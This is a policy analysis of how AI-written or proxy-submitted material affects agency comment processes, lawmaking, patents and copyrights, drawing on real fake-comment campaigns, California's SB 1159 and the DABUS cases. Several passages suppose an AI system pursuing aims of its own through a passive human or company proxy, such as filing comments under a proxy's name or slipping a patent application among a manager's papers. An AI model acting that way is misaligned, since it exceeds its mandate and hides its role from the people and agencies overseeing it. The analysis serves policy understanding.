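Drafting bills inside Congress is a larger gap, because lobbying law doesn't apply to it at all. When a House staffer asks a chatbot to write a bill on data centres, no client has paid for a contact, and the staffer started the conversation. If the chatbot's wording favours the company that built it, or some aim of its own, the bill will still carry a member's name. There is no evidence that a chatbot has slanted a bill in this way. Lawyers in the Office of Legislative Counsel would be best placed to notice, if the member sends them the draft.

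## Public comments and constituent letters

Legislatures leave many details to agencies, which usually have to invite public comments before making a rule. Anyone can comment, so an AI system's proxy would find it easier to take part in this process than to go to court. The cold-storage company's letter about diesel generators was one such comment.

An AI system could submit one strong comment under a respectable name, or thousands of ordinary comments, each under a different name. A federal agency has more reason to care about the strong comment, but a local board or a state legislator may pay more attention to the thousands of ordinary ones.

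### The duty to answer

Agencies ask for comments partly because they regulate businesses they don't run. Mary Nichols, who led California's state air regulator for 17 years, writes in the Los Angeles Times that the agency often heard from people and trade groups worried about the cost of a rule, and that it tried to tailor its rules to their concerns.

The Administrative Procedure Act generally requires federal agencies to let "interested persons" submit "data, views, or arguments" on proposed rules, consider whatever is relevant, and explain the final rule. Courts also require agencies to respond to any comment that raises a significant issue, according to *Managing Mass, Computer-Generated, and Falsely Attributed Comments* (2021), from the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a federal body that advises agencies on procedure. An agency that ignores a serious objection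 may lose in court if somebody challenges the rule.

This duty depends on what a comment contains. If the generator rule were federal and the cold-storage manager approved an AI-written comment without reading it, the agency would still have to address any real error the comment identified in its cost estimate. It is less clear that the duty would cover a comment an AI system filed in its own name, because a program may not be an "interested person". ACUS noted in 2021 that computer-generated comments might raise this issue but did not resolve it. An AI system can avoid the issue by filing under a proxy's name.

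Marcum and Paine, who both used to read and answer comments as federal officials, write in *How Many Comments is a Lot?* (2026) that the act doesn't require agencies to consider how many comments they receive. The Center for Progressive Reform, an advocacy group, warns against concluding that only experts matter. It points out that the act covers "views" as well as data, so an agency may properly consider what ordinary people prefer, even though a rulemaking isn't a vote.

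### Arguments and numbers

The largest study of federal comments suggests that good arguments get into rules. *DOCKET* (Spangher, Peale and colleagues, 2026) collected 42.3 million comments on the rules of 44 agencies from 2016 to 2026, and used language models to match commenters' claims with the provisions they addressed. Where an agency changed a provision, 10.8% of the matched comments had some of their wording in the new version, compared with 26% where it added a provision. Human reviewers agreed with 80% of a sample of these labels. The percentages apply only to comments matched to changed or new text, so an average commenter's chances are much lower. The study could link only about 18% of all comments to any agency response.

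Agencies often respond to comments without changing the rule. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) cites a study by Love of 854 federal rules, in which about two-thirds of agencies' citations to comments came with no change to the binding text. Love thinks agencies cite comments they reject to build a record that will survive in court. The paper also cites a survey of 115 former Environmental Protection Agency officials, who valued comments with data and technical recommendations, and earlier research that found mass comments had little measurable influence on final rules. Other work it reviews found that agencies respond to the number of comments as well as their content, so volume can matter, but the evidence for it is weaker.

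A large number of comments still attracts attention, and the yearly total has grown. Marcum and Paine count about 46,000 published comments a year on Regulations.gov, the main federal comment site, from 2000 to 2007, and 1.52 million a year from 2016 to 2025. A few controversial rules account for most of them.

Until September 2026, a commenter could inflate the comment count on Regulations.gov without AI or even a list of names. The site's form let anyone who attached a file state how many people it represented, up to 999,999, and added that number to the public count. In *GSA Closed the Comment Count Loophole on Regulations.gov*, Marcum and Haddad (2026) report trying this on a land-management proposal, where the count rose from 310 to over a million by the next day. Reporters had cited 500,000 comments on a proposal about federal grants that had actually received about 164,000. The General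 Services Administration, which runs the site, removed the question on September 4, 2026.

### Net neutrality in 2017

The best-known case of mass fake comments came before language models could write a convincing letter. In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) proposed repealing its net neutrality rules, which stopped internet providers from favouring some websites over others. The FCC received about 22 million comments, and nearly 18 million were fake, according to The Contrarian.

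An organised campaign against the rules produced more than 8 million comments, and a college student who supported the rules used a script to produce 7 million, according to the political scientists Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner in Brookings' *How generative AI impacts democratic engagement*. Free Press' *Pro-Democracy Groups and Leaders Urge Federal Agencies Not to Silence Public* reports that the New York attorney general's office found in 2021 that the broadband industry had funded the campaign.

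Only 6% of the comments were unique, and seven texts accounted for 38% of the total. This repetition made the fakes easy to spot, but a language model could have worded each one differently.

The industry campaign's effect is hard to establish, because the FCC had proposed repealing the rules before the comments arrived. The Contrarian's writer thinks the campaign worked, since the FCC did repeal them. Far fewer comments demonstrably got the commission's attention. The FCC took the unusual step of citing particular comments in its responses, and an earlier study that Spangher and colleagues used to test their software had traced about 1,200 such links between comments and responses.

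### The South Coast vote

In June 2025, the board of the South Coast Air Quality Management District, which regulates air pollution for more than 17 million people in and around Los Angeles, voted 7–5 against two rules on gas furnaces and water heaters. Manufacturers would have paid a fee of $50 to $500 on each gas appliance, with a target for electric heat pumps to reach 90% of sales by 2036. The district estimated that the rules would save about 2,500 lives, according to Takemura, in *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?*

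Before the vote, the district received more than 20,000 e-mails against the rules. The board's agenda items normally attract fewer than ten comments. The Los Angeles Times' *Southern California air board rejected pollution rules after flood of comments* traced the e-mails to CiviClick, a company in Washington, D.C., that advertises "the first and best AI-powered grassroots advocacy platform". Matt Klink, a public affairs consultant, had hired CiviClick. Klink is a partner in a lobbying firm whose clients include the parent company of Southern California Gas, which opposed the rules. He did not answer the newspaper's questions about who paid for the campaign.

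The district's staff had noticed that one e-mail thanked the district's executive officer, Wayne Nastri, for opposing a rule that his own agency had written. Several messages appeared to be from different people but came from a single CiviClick address, though this might have an innocent explanation if a service sends mail for its users. Staff then contacted 172 of the people named on the e-mails. Of the five who replied, two confirmed that they had sent a letter and three said they knew nothing about it.

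Three denials justify an investigation, but five replies are too few to show how many of the 20,000 e-mails were false. People who had never heard of the letters may have been more likely to reply, or less likely if they took the inquiry for spam. The district drew no firm conclusion. CiviClick's chief executive, Chazz Clevinger, suggested that the three had forgotten, since nearly a year had passed. He also said the company had contacted over half a million people in the region from its database. If so, only about one in 25 had to agree to produce 20,000 e-mails.

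It is also unclear whether AI wrote any of the e-mails. Clevinger says it did not, although CiviClick offers AI writing tools and uses them in other campaigns. *Barrage of Emails From AI Politics Platform Defeats Clean Air Initiative*, by Wilkins, reports that the company advertised an AI message generator with "auto-randomizing" text. Dylan Plummer of the Sierra Club, an environmental group that supported the rules, is "highly skeptical" of the denial. Clevinger could settle the matter by explaining how the company produced the letters, but he cites confidentiality agreements.

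It is unclear whether the campaign decided the vote. Unnamed insiders told the Los Angeles Times that it almost certainly influenced the board, and Klink said in a sponsored article that it "made a massive difference in turning the tide". But Klink is a consultant and has good reason to take credit. By his own count, almost 40 local governments and almost 100 business and community groups also opposed the rules. Janet Nguyen, a board member who voted no, objected that the rules would raise the cost of household appliances, a concern she could have had without the e-mails. Still, two members changing sides would have reversed the result, so the campaign did not need to persuade many.

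If CiviClick did use AI, the use was human-directed, because Klink's campaign set the aim. A resident whose name goes on a letter without permission is an unusual proxy because they have done nothing, whereas the cold-storage manager clicked "approve".

### Borrowed names and reversed opinions

A campaign in the San Francisco Bay Area provides firmer evidence of messages sent in other people's names. Board members of the Bay Area Air District received e-mails asking the district to study the economic effects of its rules, which it is already required to do. Sierra Club's *Advocates Call for Investigation into AI Campaign that Used Residents' Identities* (2026) reports that a watchdog group obtained 85 of the e-mails through a public records request, and that the San Francisco Chronicle confirmed at least 10 were sent without the named person's consent. One of those people, Anthony Clewis,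 said, "This was forged. I never wrote the letter."

The sender was the Common Sense Coalition, a project of a business group whose members include Chevron. It used a platform called Speak4, which advertises custom AI-written letters, but the business group denies that AI played any part. The e-mails went directly to board members rather than into a public file, so outsiders could check them only by making a records request. CleanTechnica's *California Lawmakers Urge Attorney General to Investigate AI Astroturf Campaign* (2026) reports that state lawmakers asked California's attorney general to investigate.

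Two county commissioners in North Carolina replied to e-mails sent through CiviClick in support of a gas pipeline, but the constituents did not know what the commissioners were talking about.

The Paramount letters of 2026 involved AI more clearly, and their senders were willing. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, was suing with 11 other states to block the film studio's takeover of Warner Bros. Discovery. In August a group called Neighbors for Strong Communities sent Californians text messages warning that Paramount might leave the state unless Bonta settled. Its website offered to help people write to him and asked them to describe a time when they had struggled to find work.

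An archival film producer named Antell tried the software and wrote about the result in The Contrarian. She typed a 14-word message thanking Bonta for working to "BLOCK THE MERGER". The software produced a ready-to-send draft with her name, e-mail address and ZIP code. The draft described a spell of unemployment she had never mentioned and urged Bonta to drop his opposition to the merger.

The group's co-founder, Tanner Kelly, also founded Influent, the company that supplied the software. He calls the letters "AI-assisted" and points out that users can review them first. He says the campaign is independent of Paramount but won't say who pays for it. Antell opposes the merger and tested the site once. Her account shows that the software could reverse a view the user had stated in capital letters, but not how many people's views it reversed.

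A user who sent such a draft without reading it would have only nominal control over her own letter. If Bonta's office telephoned her, she would truthfully confirm that she had sent it. A human client had presumably chosen the letter's conclusion. But a chatbot with a political aim of its own could also choose the conclusion for people who ask it for help with a letter, without paying anyone or forging a name. No case of this has come to light.

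### Whether officials can tell the difference

In 2020 Kreps and Kriner tested whether legislators would treat AI-written letters as real mail. Students wrote left-wing and right-wing letters on guns, reproductive rights, education, health care, policing and taxes. The researchers trained GPT-3, then OpenAI's most advanced language model, on these letters and had it write more. They then sent 32,398 e-mails, some by students and some by GPT-3, to about 7,200 state legislators and compared how often the legislators replied to each kind.

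Legislators replied to the AI's e-mails only about 2 percentage points less often than to e-mails written by people. The reply rates were almost identical on guns and health care, and slightly higher for the AI on education, though that difference could be due to chance. On policing, reproductive rights and taxes, the AI's reply rate was about 4 points lower. Some of its e-mails contained obvious mistakes, such as one in which "Rebecca Johnson" was described as a single father.

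The test measured only whether offices replied, so it doesn't show whether the letters changed anyone's mind. It also compared the AI with students who wrote on request, and a real constituent who mentioned a local school or road might have gotten more replies than either. GPT-3 is obsolete, and current models rarely make such mistakes, so the 2-point gap is best read as a historical upper limit on how much the AI's writing revealed its source.

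Better writing doesn't necessarily bring better results. *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (2025) compared petitions from before and after the platform gave its users an AI writing tool. Human raters found the later petitions more persuasive, with an average score of 3.12 against 2.46 for the earlier ones, but the later petitions were no more successful.

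In the newest test, Spangher and colleagues asked five models, including GPT-5, to comment on proposals from 558 federal rulemakings without giving them a position to argue. In the basic version of the test, only 18% to 30% of the models' points matched one that a human commenter had made. The models also tended to be agreeable. GPT-5 mini opposed the proposal in 5.1% of its points, compared with 30.4% for humans, and usually suggested a modification instead. It argued mostly about procedure and almost never from personal experience. On issues that people had also raised, most models sided most often with government commenters and least often with labour unions. Telling the models to write as a union or a company changed this only a little.

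These models are more than a year old, and a campaign would tell its model which position to argue. The result matters more for individuals who ask a chatbot to "write a comment on this rule" and send whatever comes back. If enough people did that, agencies would receive comments that were milder and more procedural than the public's actual opinions. In 2023, Nay predicted this drift for lobbying.

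Officials who suspect that some letters are AI-written may start to discount all their mail, and people who expect their letters to be discounted may stop writing. Schiff, Schiff and Dietrich set out to study whether knowing about AI-written letters changes how the public takes part in *The Second Order Effects of LLMs and Generative AI on Political Communication* (2025). Kreps and Kriner suggest that legislators rely more on polls and town meetings, which cost more than reading e-mail but are harder to fake.

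### What California's SB 1159 does

State senator Christopher Cabaldon introduced SB 1159 soon after the South Coast story appeared. It takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to Sheppard's *California Government Access Law Amendments* (2026), a law firm's note. It amends seven laws on public records, open meetings, state rulemaking, environmental review and coastal planning. The enacted text, which GovBuddy reproduces, has four main parts:

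- **Who counts:** "person", "member of the public" and similar terms in these laws do not include AI systems, autonomous agents or robots.
- **False participants:** nobody may knowingly use AI to falsely represent that a human being appeared before an agency, sent it information or otherwise dealt with it.
- **People who use AI:** a human may use AI to help with their own participation, for example because of a disability, if the volume and frequency are "reasonably consistent with ordinary participation by a natural person".
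- **Checking:** agencies may use certain verification tools to find out whether AI is present.

The ban on false participants is the most useful part of the bill because it applies to the people behind a campaign. California's earlier bot law covers only attempts to sell something or influence an election, so it doesn't cover a fake letter to an air board. But it isn't clear that the new ban would have stopped any of the campaigns that led to it. CiviClick and the Bay Area group say they didn't use AI, and if that's true, the ban wouldn't apply to them. CiviClick supports the bill and says its platform already complies. The Paramount letters did use AI, but a real person sent each one.

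The "ordinary participation" limit has a similar weakness. The law sets no number, and 20,000 people who each send one letter are all participating in an ordinary way. The limit would affect someone who used an AI agent to send an agency hundreds of comments or records requests. Even then, it is a condition on a permission, and the law doesn't specify what an agency should do when someone exceeds it.

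Companies remain persons, which is the most important point for an AI system with a proxy. Several of the amended laws define "person" to include corporations and limited liability companies. If Cold Chain Alliance, the shell company whose manager approves whatever its software proposes, sends a comment to a California agency, the company is the commenter. The exclusion of AI systems doesn't plainly apply, because the system has not commented in its own right. The ban on false participants doesn't plainly apply either, because a company can comment without pretending to be a human being, and a real manager approved the comment.

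An agency that wanted to reject the comment could cite the bill's statement of intent, which refers to humans and "legally recognized entities capable of genuine participation in democratic governance". A company run by software arguably isn't such an entity. The argument is reasonable, but it uses a general statement of purpose to narrow a definition that expressly names companies, and no court has considered it.

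### Objections to the bill

Two civil liberties groups opposed SB 1159, mainly because officials would have to decide who is human. The analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quotes both. Oakland Privacy argued that officials had no clear criteria for deciding this and could not do so accurately without invading commenters' privacy. People may speak anonymously or under an alias at local public meetings in California, so identity checks would remove an existing protection. The group added that genuine campaigns also send thousands of similar e-mails.

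The First Amendment Coalition feared that a city could declare someone to be an AI and refuse their request for records. It gave the example of a reporter or researcher who uses AI to send the same request to agencies across the state. It also thought the bill was unnecessary because agencies can already ask people to narrow requests that are too broad or burdensome.

The committee said that because no government agency currently treats AI systems as people, it was "not entirely clear what effect this bill will have". It proposed the allowance for people who use AI and the ban on false participants, and Cabaldon accepted both.

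Cabaldon responds to the charge that the bill does nothing by saying that agencies face deadlines. California agencies must respond to a records request within 10 days and must let members of the public speak at meetings. He told the Los Angeles Times that "AI is not entitled to 10 days, AI is not entitled to three minutes" at a school board meeting. Vacaville's vice mayor has complained that AI-generated records requests are slowing the city's responses to residents. On this view, the bill lets officials put such requests aside. In a press release, *Bill to Stop AI Bots from Flooding Public Comment Moves Forward*, Cabaldon's office also presented the bill as a defence of ordinary Californians against interest groups with "expensive bot armies".

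That is a fair reply to the committee but not to the civil liberties groups, because a clerk who may ignore AI systems still has to identify them. The allowance for people who use AI helps the First Amendment Coalition's reporter only if a judge considers several hundred requests "ordinary". As evidence of the threat, the bill's findings cite a British service, apparently Objector, that writes objections to planning applications. Objector's founders built it after spending hundreds of hours fighting a conversion near their home. Yet a Californian who used a similar service to write one letter would be doing what the bill allows.

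### Detecting AI text and checking names

Software can often recognise AI-written text, but its error rate matters when an agency receives thousands of letters. The detection method in the petition study flagged 9.4% of a sample of petitions written before the platform had an AI tool. Some of those writers may have used another chatbot, but if all the flags were wrong, the same method would wrongly flag about 1,880 of 20,000 letters written by humans. The detector that Shah and Levy used on court complaints flagged only one of 800 from before 2023, a rate that would flag 25 of the 20,000 letters. But a short e-mail gives a detector much less text to analyse than a complaint does, and a sender can rewrite the text until it passes.

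SB 1159's verification tools may not help with letters. They come from another California law, the AI Transparency Act, which requires the makers of large AI systems to offer a free detection tool. According to the committee's analysis, that tool covers audio, images and video. It could expose a fake face on a video call, but most comments arrive as text.

Detection also doesn't address what went wrong in most of these campaigns:

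| Campaign | The problem | Would a detector of AI text have revealed it? |
|---|---|---|
| Net neutrality, 2017 | Millions of fake comments, mostly copies | No, but a search for duplicates did |
| South Coast, 2025 | Three of the five people who replied had no knowledge of their letters | Not if CiviClick's denial is true |
| Bay Area | At least 10 people had not consented | Not if the business group's denial is true |
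| Paramount, 2026 | Software reversed a user's opinion | It might have flagged the letter, but not the reversal |

Asking people whether they sent a letter works better because it tests consent directly, but it is slow, and the South Coast district got only five answers from 172 attempts. Checking when comments are submitted would be more efficient. The South Coast district is considering a secure website for comments, and the Bay Area district has indicated it may replace its e-mail system with one. A site could send each commenter a copy of the letter and ask for confirmation before officials saw it. This would stop forged names and give someone in Antell's position a second chance to read the draft. It would not stop a manager who confirms everything, and it might deter people without an e-mail address or a settled immigration status.

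### Federal advice and practice

ACUS published its recommendations in June 2021, before ChatGPT existed. It distinguished mass comments (large numbers of often identical letters) from computer-generated comments and from comments submitted under the name of someone who didn't send them. It deliberately avoided treating mass comments as abuse, a point on which advocacy groups had lobbied it. It advised agencies to use software to group identical comments, and to let people remove or anonymise comments that falsely carry their names. It also said that an agency relying on a comment it knows to be computer-generated or falsely attributed should disclose this when it publishes the rule. ACUS took no position on whether the number of comments should influence a decision.

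Its advice on computer-generated comments is now the most outdated. It defined these as comments whose substance comes from software rather than a human, and recommended that agencies flag them or store them separately where feasible. In 2021 that mostly meant bots, but today it might include a comment by a farmer who described a problem to a chatbot and sent the result. It isn't obvious why an agency should store that comment separately. The definition would also cover the cold-storage company's unread letter, which an agency would have no way to recognise as computer-generated.

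ACUS also recommended tests such as reCAPTCHA, which check that a human is using the website. Regulations.gov already had one, but these tests don't identify the human. The site also has a separate connection that lets organisations submit comments in bulk. Neither the test nor the bulk connection would reveal whether the person who submitted a comment had chosen its position.

A bill in Congress, H.R. 9643, would go further by requiring agencies to verify that comments come from humans, according to the Office of Rep. Clay Higgins, its sponsor. LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2026) records that the House passed an earlier version in May 2024 and that a committee approved the new one 24 to 19 on July 22, 2026. The substitute text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Comment Integrity and Management Act* (2026) calls mass comments "a vital part of the regulatory process", which addresses one objection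 that civil liberties groups raised in California. But a passive manager could pass this check, as with reCAPTCHA, because the manager is human.

Agencies could instead limit the effect of mass comments. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) proposes that they use AI to group comments by the issues they raise, flag near-duplicates from a single source and document how they dealt with each objection. Ten thousand differently worded letters making the same argument would then count as one argument, whoever wrote them. At least seven federal agencies already report using AI to help analyse comments, according to Spangher and colleagues. Grouping would work best for technical questions. On questions of values, such as whether people would accept more expensive water heaters for cleaner air, how many people hold each view also matters, and a summary by issue would leave that out.

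Grouping would also not affect a single well-argued comment from a company like Cold Chain Alliance, and perhaps it shouldn't. If the comment points out a real mistake in the rule, the agency is better off knowing. A comment about what a company wants, like the generator letter, is a harder case.

ACUS is reviewing how agencies handle comments and is taking submissions until December 28, 2026. Its notice mentions "algorithmic tools" for processing comments but does not specifically mention AI, according to National Law Review's *The Administrative Conference of the United States Seeks Input*.

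## Patents and copyrights claimed in a human's name

Patents and copyrights give their owners legal rights, while a persuasive comment may change a rule but gives its sender none. A patent owner can stop others from making, using or selling an invention, usually until 20 years after the application date, and can sue people who do so or charge them for permission. A copyright owner has similar control over copies of a text, picture or program. According to the federal appeals court ruling *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (D.C. Circuit, 2025), copyright begins when the author creates the work and generally lasts for the author's life plus 70 years.

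Through a proxy, an AI system could use patents and copyrights to collect royalties, which would pay for lawyers and lobbyists, or to take a rival's product off the market. Companies can own both kinds of rights. The obstacle is that a patent must name a human inventor, and an American copyright must begin with a human author, even if an employer owns the copyright from the start.

### Thaler's open claims for AI

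Stephen Thaler, a computer scientist in Missouri, has spent years testing whether an AI system can legally be an inventor or an author. He says his system DABUS (Device for the Autonomous Bootstrapping of Unified Science) invented an emergency light beacon and a food container with a fractal wall. From 2018 he applied for patents on both in several countries, naming DABUS as the inventor. According to the UK Supreme Court's *Thaler v Comptroller-General of Patents, Designs and Trade Marks* (2023), he and his collaborators wanted to establish that AI systems can invent and that their owners can patent the results.

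In the United States, Thaler signed the required inventor's statement on DABUS's behalf, along with a document transferring DABUS's rights to himself. The patent office found that neither application had a valid inventor. The Federal Circuit, the appeals court for patent cases, agreed in *Thaler v. Vidal* (2022). The Patent Act defines an inventor as an "individual", and the judges held that this word means a human unless Congress indicates otherwise. The Act also uses "himself or herself" for inventors, never "itself". Thaler argued that patents for AI inventions would encourage innovation, but the judges called this speculative and saw no reason to depart from the Act's clear text. They did not decide whether humans who invent with AI's help can get a patent.

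The UK Supreme Court unanimously ruled against Thaler in December 2023. British law defines an inventor as the "actual deviser" of an invention, and the court held that only a human can be one. Thaler also argued that he owned whatever DABUS produced because he owned DABUS, much as a farmer who owns a cow owns its calf. The court replied that this principle applies to physical property, not inventions. In the Court of Appeal, Lord Justice Birss had agreed that a machine can't be an inventor but would still have let the applications proceed. He reasoned that Thaler had honestly stated who he thought the inventor was, and that it wasn't the patent office's job to decide whether he was right.

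Thaler did better in Germany, where he offered his own name as a fallback. In *DABUS* (2024), the Federal Court of Justice refused to accept DABUS as the inventor but accepted a form that named Thaler and added that he had prompted DABUS to generate the invention. The court held that a human whose contribution significantly influenced the result can be the inventor, even if an AI system contributed more. It did not decide whether owning the system, starting its search or choosing among its results is enough. It thought some human contribution could always be found, because no known system looks for inventions without any human preparation or influence. That may still be literally true, since somebody has to set up every system. But if an agent chooses its own research problem, installing it seems a weak reason to call someone an inventor.

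In 2019, Thaler applied to register the copyright in a picture, "A Recent Entrance to Paradise", naming a system called the Creativity Machine as the sole author and himself as the owner. The Copyright Office refused, and in March 2025 the D.C. Circuit upheld the refusal. The Copyright Act doesn't define "author", so the judges looked at how Congress used the word throughout the act. In the act, authors own property, die, leave widows and children, sign documents and form intentions, while machines appear only as tools. The judges added that none of these traits is essential by itself. For example, married women in the nineteenth century wrote copyrighted books when the law did not let them own the copyrights.

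Thaler pointed out that companies count as authors of what their employees create. The court answered that Congress wrote only that an employer is "considered the author", which transfers a right that a human's work has already created. In *Reply Brief in Support of Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*, Thaler's lawyer, Abbott (2026), told the Supreme Court that other parts of the Copyright Act refer to authors that are "legal entities" and define an anonymous work as one that identifies no natural person (a human) as its author. These are reasonable arguments from the text, but they show only that a company can be the author on record, not that a work can exist without a human creator.

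On March 2, 2026, the Supreme Court declined without comment to hear the case (Bomboy, 2026, *Supreme Court denies artificial intelligence authorship claim for artwork copyright*). The Court can still consider the human-author rule in a later case, according to Morgan Lewis' *US Supreme Court Declines to Consider Whether AI Alone Can Create Copyrighted* (2026). No court decided whether building and using the machine made Thaler himself the author. He had not made that argument to the Copyright Office, and the D.C. Circuit held that he had raised it too late.

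### Leaving the AI system off the form

The UK Supreme Court noted that Thaler had never claimed that he was the inventor and that he had used DABUS as "a highly sophisticated tool". If he had, the judges wrote, the outcome "might well have been different".

An American applicant who names a human as the inventor will face few questions about it. The USPTO's *Revised Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions*, published on November 28, 2025, requires examiners to reject any application that lists an AI system as an inventor. If an application lists only humans, examiners generally presume that they are the real inventors. So if DABUS did invent the container, an application that truthfully named it would be rejected, while one that falsely named Thaler would ordinarily go on to the next stage.

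The new guidance replaced a February 2024 version that had examiners assess AI-assisted inventions using the *Pannu* factors, a test from a 1998 case about joint inventors. The test requires each person to have contributed significantly to the invention, to have made a contribution that isn't trivial compared with the whole, and to have done more than explain existing knowledge to the real inventors. The office now applies it only when two or more humans claim to have invented something together, because an AI system is not a person and so can't be a joint inventor. It treats AI systems as instruments, like laboratory equipment, even when they generate ideas.

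A lone applicant must instead satisfy the traditional test of *conception*, which requires the inventor to have formed a definite and permanent idea of the complete invention. A general goal or research plan is not enough. The idea must be clear enough that someone with ordinary skill could carry it out without extensive research or experimentation.

Rich and Borella (2025) note that both versions rest on the same court decisions. They attribute the change to the new administration, which wants examiners to be more flexible and more willing to grant patents. They seem right about examiners, but a lone inventor may find conception harder to prove in court. Someone who contributed one significant part of an idea might have passed the *Pannu* test but might not be able to show that the complete idea was theirs.

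Patent offices abroad don't check named inventors much more closely. The UK Supreme Court observed that the British office lacks the resources to investigate every claim an applicant makes. The German Federal Court of Justice held that the German office is in principle not responsible for checking whether the named inventor is the right one. None of the three offices appears to have published figures on how often it investigates a named inventor.

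### A refrigerant filed under the manager's name

Suppose the cold-storage company tells its AI system to cut the cost of cooling. The system decides to look for a new refrigerant, designs several thousand molecules, picks one and pays an outside laboratory to make and test it. The compound works. The system then drafts a patent application that names the operations manager as the sole inventor. The manager signs the inventor's declaration without reading it and transfers the rights to the company.

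The examiner compares the molecule with earlier publications to decide whether it is new and non-obvious. The form does not prompt the examiner to ask how the manager, who is not a chemist, thought of the molecule. If the molecule passes, the company gets its patent.

The most likely challenger is a competitor that the company has sued for selling the refrigerant. The competitor could argue that the patent is invalid because the manager invented nothing. It would have to prove this by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than most civil claims require. Its lawyers could question the manager under oath and demand the system's logs.

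The logs would have to show that the system settled on the molecule before the manager knew about it, and that the manager supplied only the general goal of cheaper cooling. The laboratory's records would matter too, because American courts can correct a patent that names the wrong inventor. If a chemist there had redesigned the molecule, a court could substitute the chemist's name and the patent might survive, but the court would have no correct name to substitute if no human conceived the molecule.

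| What the evidence shows | Likely result in the United States |
|---|---|
| The manager worked out the molecule and used the system to test it | The patent stands |
| The manager set detailed chemical requirements and chose among the system's candidates | Unclear |
| A laboratory chemist redesigned the molecule | The patent can survive if a court corrects the inventor's name |
| The system designed and chose the molecule, and humans gave it only a goal | The patent falls |

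Many real disputes would probably resemble the case in the second row. The 2024 guidance warned that someone who merely recognises the value of an AI system's output is not necessarily an inventor, but the USPTO withdrew that guidance and did not repeat the warning. In Germany, even the case in the last row might be arguable, because the judges left open whether starting the search is enough.

Conception is also easier to fake than it sounds, because the usual evidence is that the inventor could describe the invention in detail, and a manager who read the system's report before signing could do that. The competitor would need dated records showing where the description came from, and might not be able to meet the standard of proof if the company had deleted the logs.

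The manager also risks prosecution, because a wilfully false inventor's declaration is a federal crime punishable by up to five years in prison. A court can refuse to enforce a patent that someone obtained by deliberately deceiving the patent office. Both outcomes depend on what the manager knew. A manager who sincerely believed that the person in charge of the software counts as the inventor would have a good defence, though a court could still invalidate the patent.

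The result would be the same if the company used the system only to schedule deliveries and the system had slipped the patent application in among the manager's routine papers for a purpose of its own. Under patent law, the result depends on who conceived the molecule, regardless of who wanted the patent.

### Disclosing AI material in a copyright application

Unlike the patent office, the U.S. Copyright Office requires applicants to disclose that a work includes AI-generated content and to briefly explain what the human author contributed (*Copyright Registration Guidance*, 2023). Chauvet and Mottahed (2025) explain in *When Registering Works Incorporating AI-Generated Material, It Pays to Be Truthful* that applicants must exclude any appreciable amount of AI material from their claim. The duty is retroactive, so people who registered such works earlier should correct their registrations.

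The US Copyright Office doesn't treat someone who only writes a prompt as an author. If a user asks for a poem about copyright law in Shakespeare's style, the AI system determines the rhymes, words and structure, so the Office won't register the poem. The Office will register a human's creative arrangement of AI material, or sufficiently creative changes to it, but the copyright covers only what the human added.

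The Copyright Office's human-author rule can exclude works that took a lot of effort. Abbott cites a picture that won a prize at the Colorado State Fair in 2022. Its maker had entered prompts and revisions at least 624 times, and the Office still refused to register it. The rule may change, however. Patently-O's *Government Urges Supreme Court to Deny AI Copyright Case* (2026) finds that the government's brief against Thaler described the rule more permissively than the Office does.

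The US Copyright Office receives roughly half a million applications a year. It generally accepts what applicants tell it unless a statement is implausible or conflicts with something it already knows. In the best-known case of non-disclosure, the Office registered a comic book, *Zarya of the Dawn*, then learned from social media that AI had generated the images. It cancelled the registration and issued a narrower one covering the text and the arrangement of words and pictures, but not the images. A creator whose use of AI never came up online would probably have kept the original registration.

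Someone who knowingly makes a false statement about an important fact in a copyright application faces a fine of up to $2,500. Losing the registration could be worse than the fine, because American authors generally need one before they can sue for infringement. If an opponent in a lawsuit alleges that the applicant knowingly included false information, the judge must ask the Copyright Office whether it would have refused registration had it known the truth.

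As Chauvet and Mottahed note, the applicant must actually have known that the information was wrong, which helps a passive proxy. If the cold-storage manager registered a training manual without realising that AI had written it, the mistake alone might not invalidate the registration. An opponent could still argue that the manual had no copyright because no human wrote it.

A company might not have to name a human. When employees create a work as part of their jobs, the application lists the employer as the author, so the cold-storage company could register the manual in its own name. If no human wrote the manual, the claim would be wrong under the D.C. Circuit's rule, but nobody could tell that from the register.

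### Laws that give the output to the user

Under Arkansas's House Bill 1876 of 2025, as Mondaq summarises it, the person who gives a generative AI tool its input or directive owns the resulting content, provided it doesn't infringe existing copyrights or other intellectual property rights. The person who typed the Shakespeare prompt would therefore own the poem in Arkansas but have no federal copyright in it.

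The value of that ownership is unclear. Federal copyright law overrides equivalent state rights, so Arkansas probably can't let the user stop strangers from copying the poem. The Arkansas law could still settle a dispute between a user and the company that supplied the tool. It gives AI systems no rights, and it is hard to apply when a system writes something unprompted, since no one gave the directive.

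Britain's 1988 copyright act goes further, treating the person who made the necessary arrangements for a computer-generated work as its author. A human who had set up the system could therefore truthfully claim authorship of a work that the U.S. Copyright Office would refuse to register. Chinese courts have also recognised copyright in AI-generated images, according to Abbott.

### Automated takedown notices

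Copyright owners can act against copies online without going to court, and software has done much of this work for more than a decade. Under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998, a website can avoid liability for what its users post if it promptly removes material when an owner sends a notice. The notice must be signed by someone authorised to act for the owner and state a good-faith belief that the use is unlawful. The copyright doesn't have to be registered. Large owners hire firms whose programs search the web and send these notices in bulk, often without a human looking at the individual pages. Human control is then only nominal, and no court has received filings made this way in such numbers.

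The best evidence on errors is old. *Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice* (Urban, Karaganis and Schofield, 2016) studied a random sample from more than 108 million removal requests sent over six months in 2013, mostly to Google's search engine. In about one request in 25, the material didn't match the work it had allegedly copied, which implies about 4.5 million such mistakes. Nearly 30% of the requests raised some question about their validity, though some of these may have been correct, because the researchers could not decide every legal question from the notice and the page. The programs that sent the requests mostly matched titles and keywords. Current AI models should make fewer crude mismatches, but the study can't show how well they would judge the legal questions.

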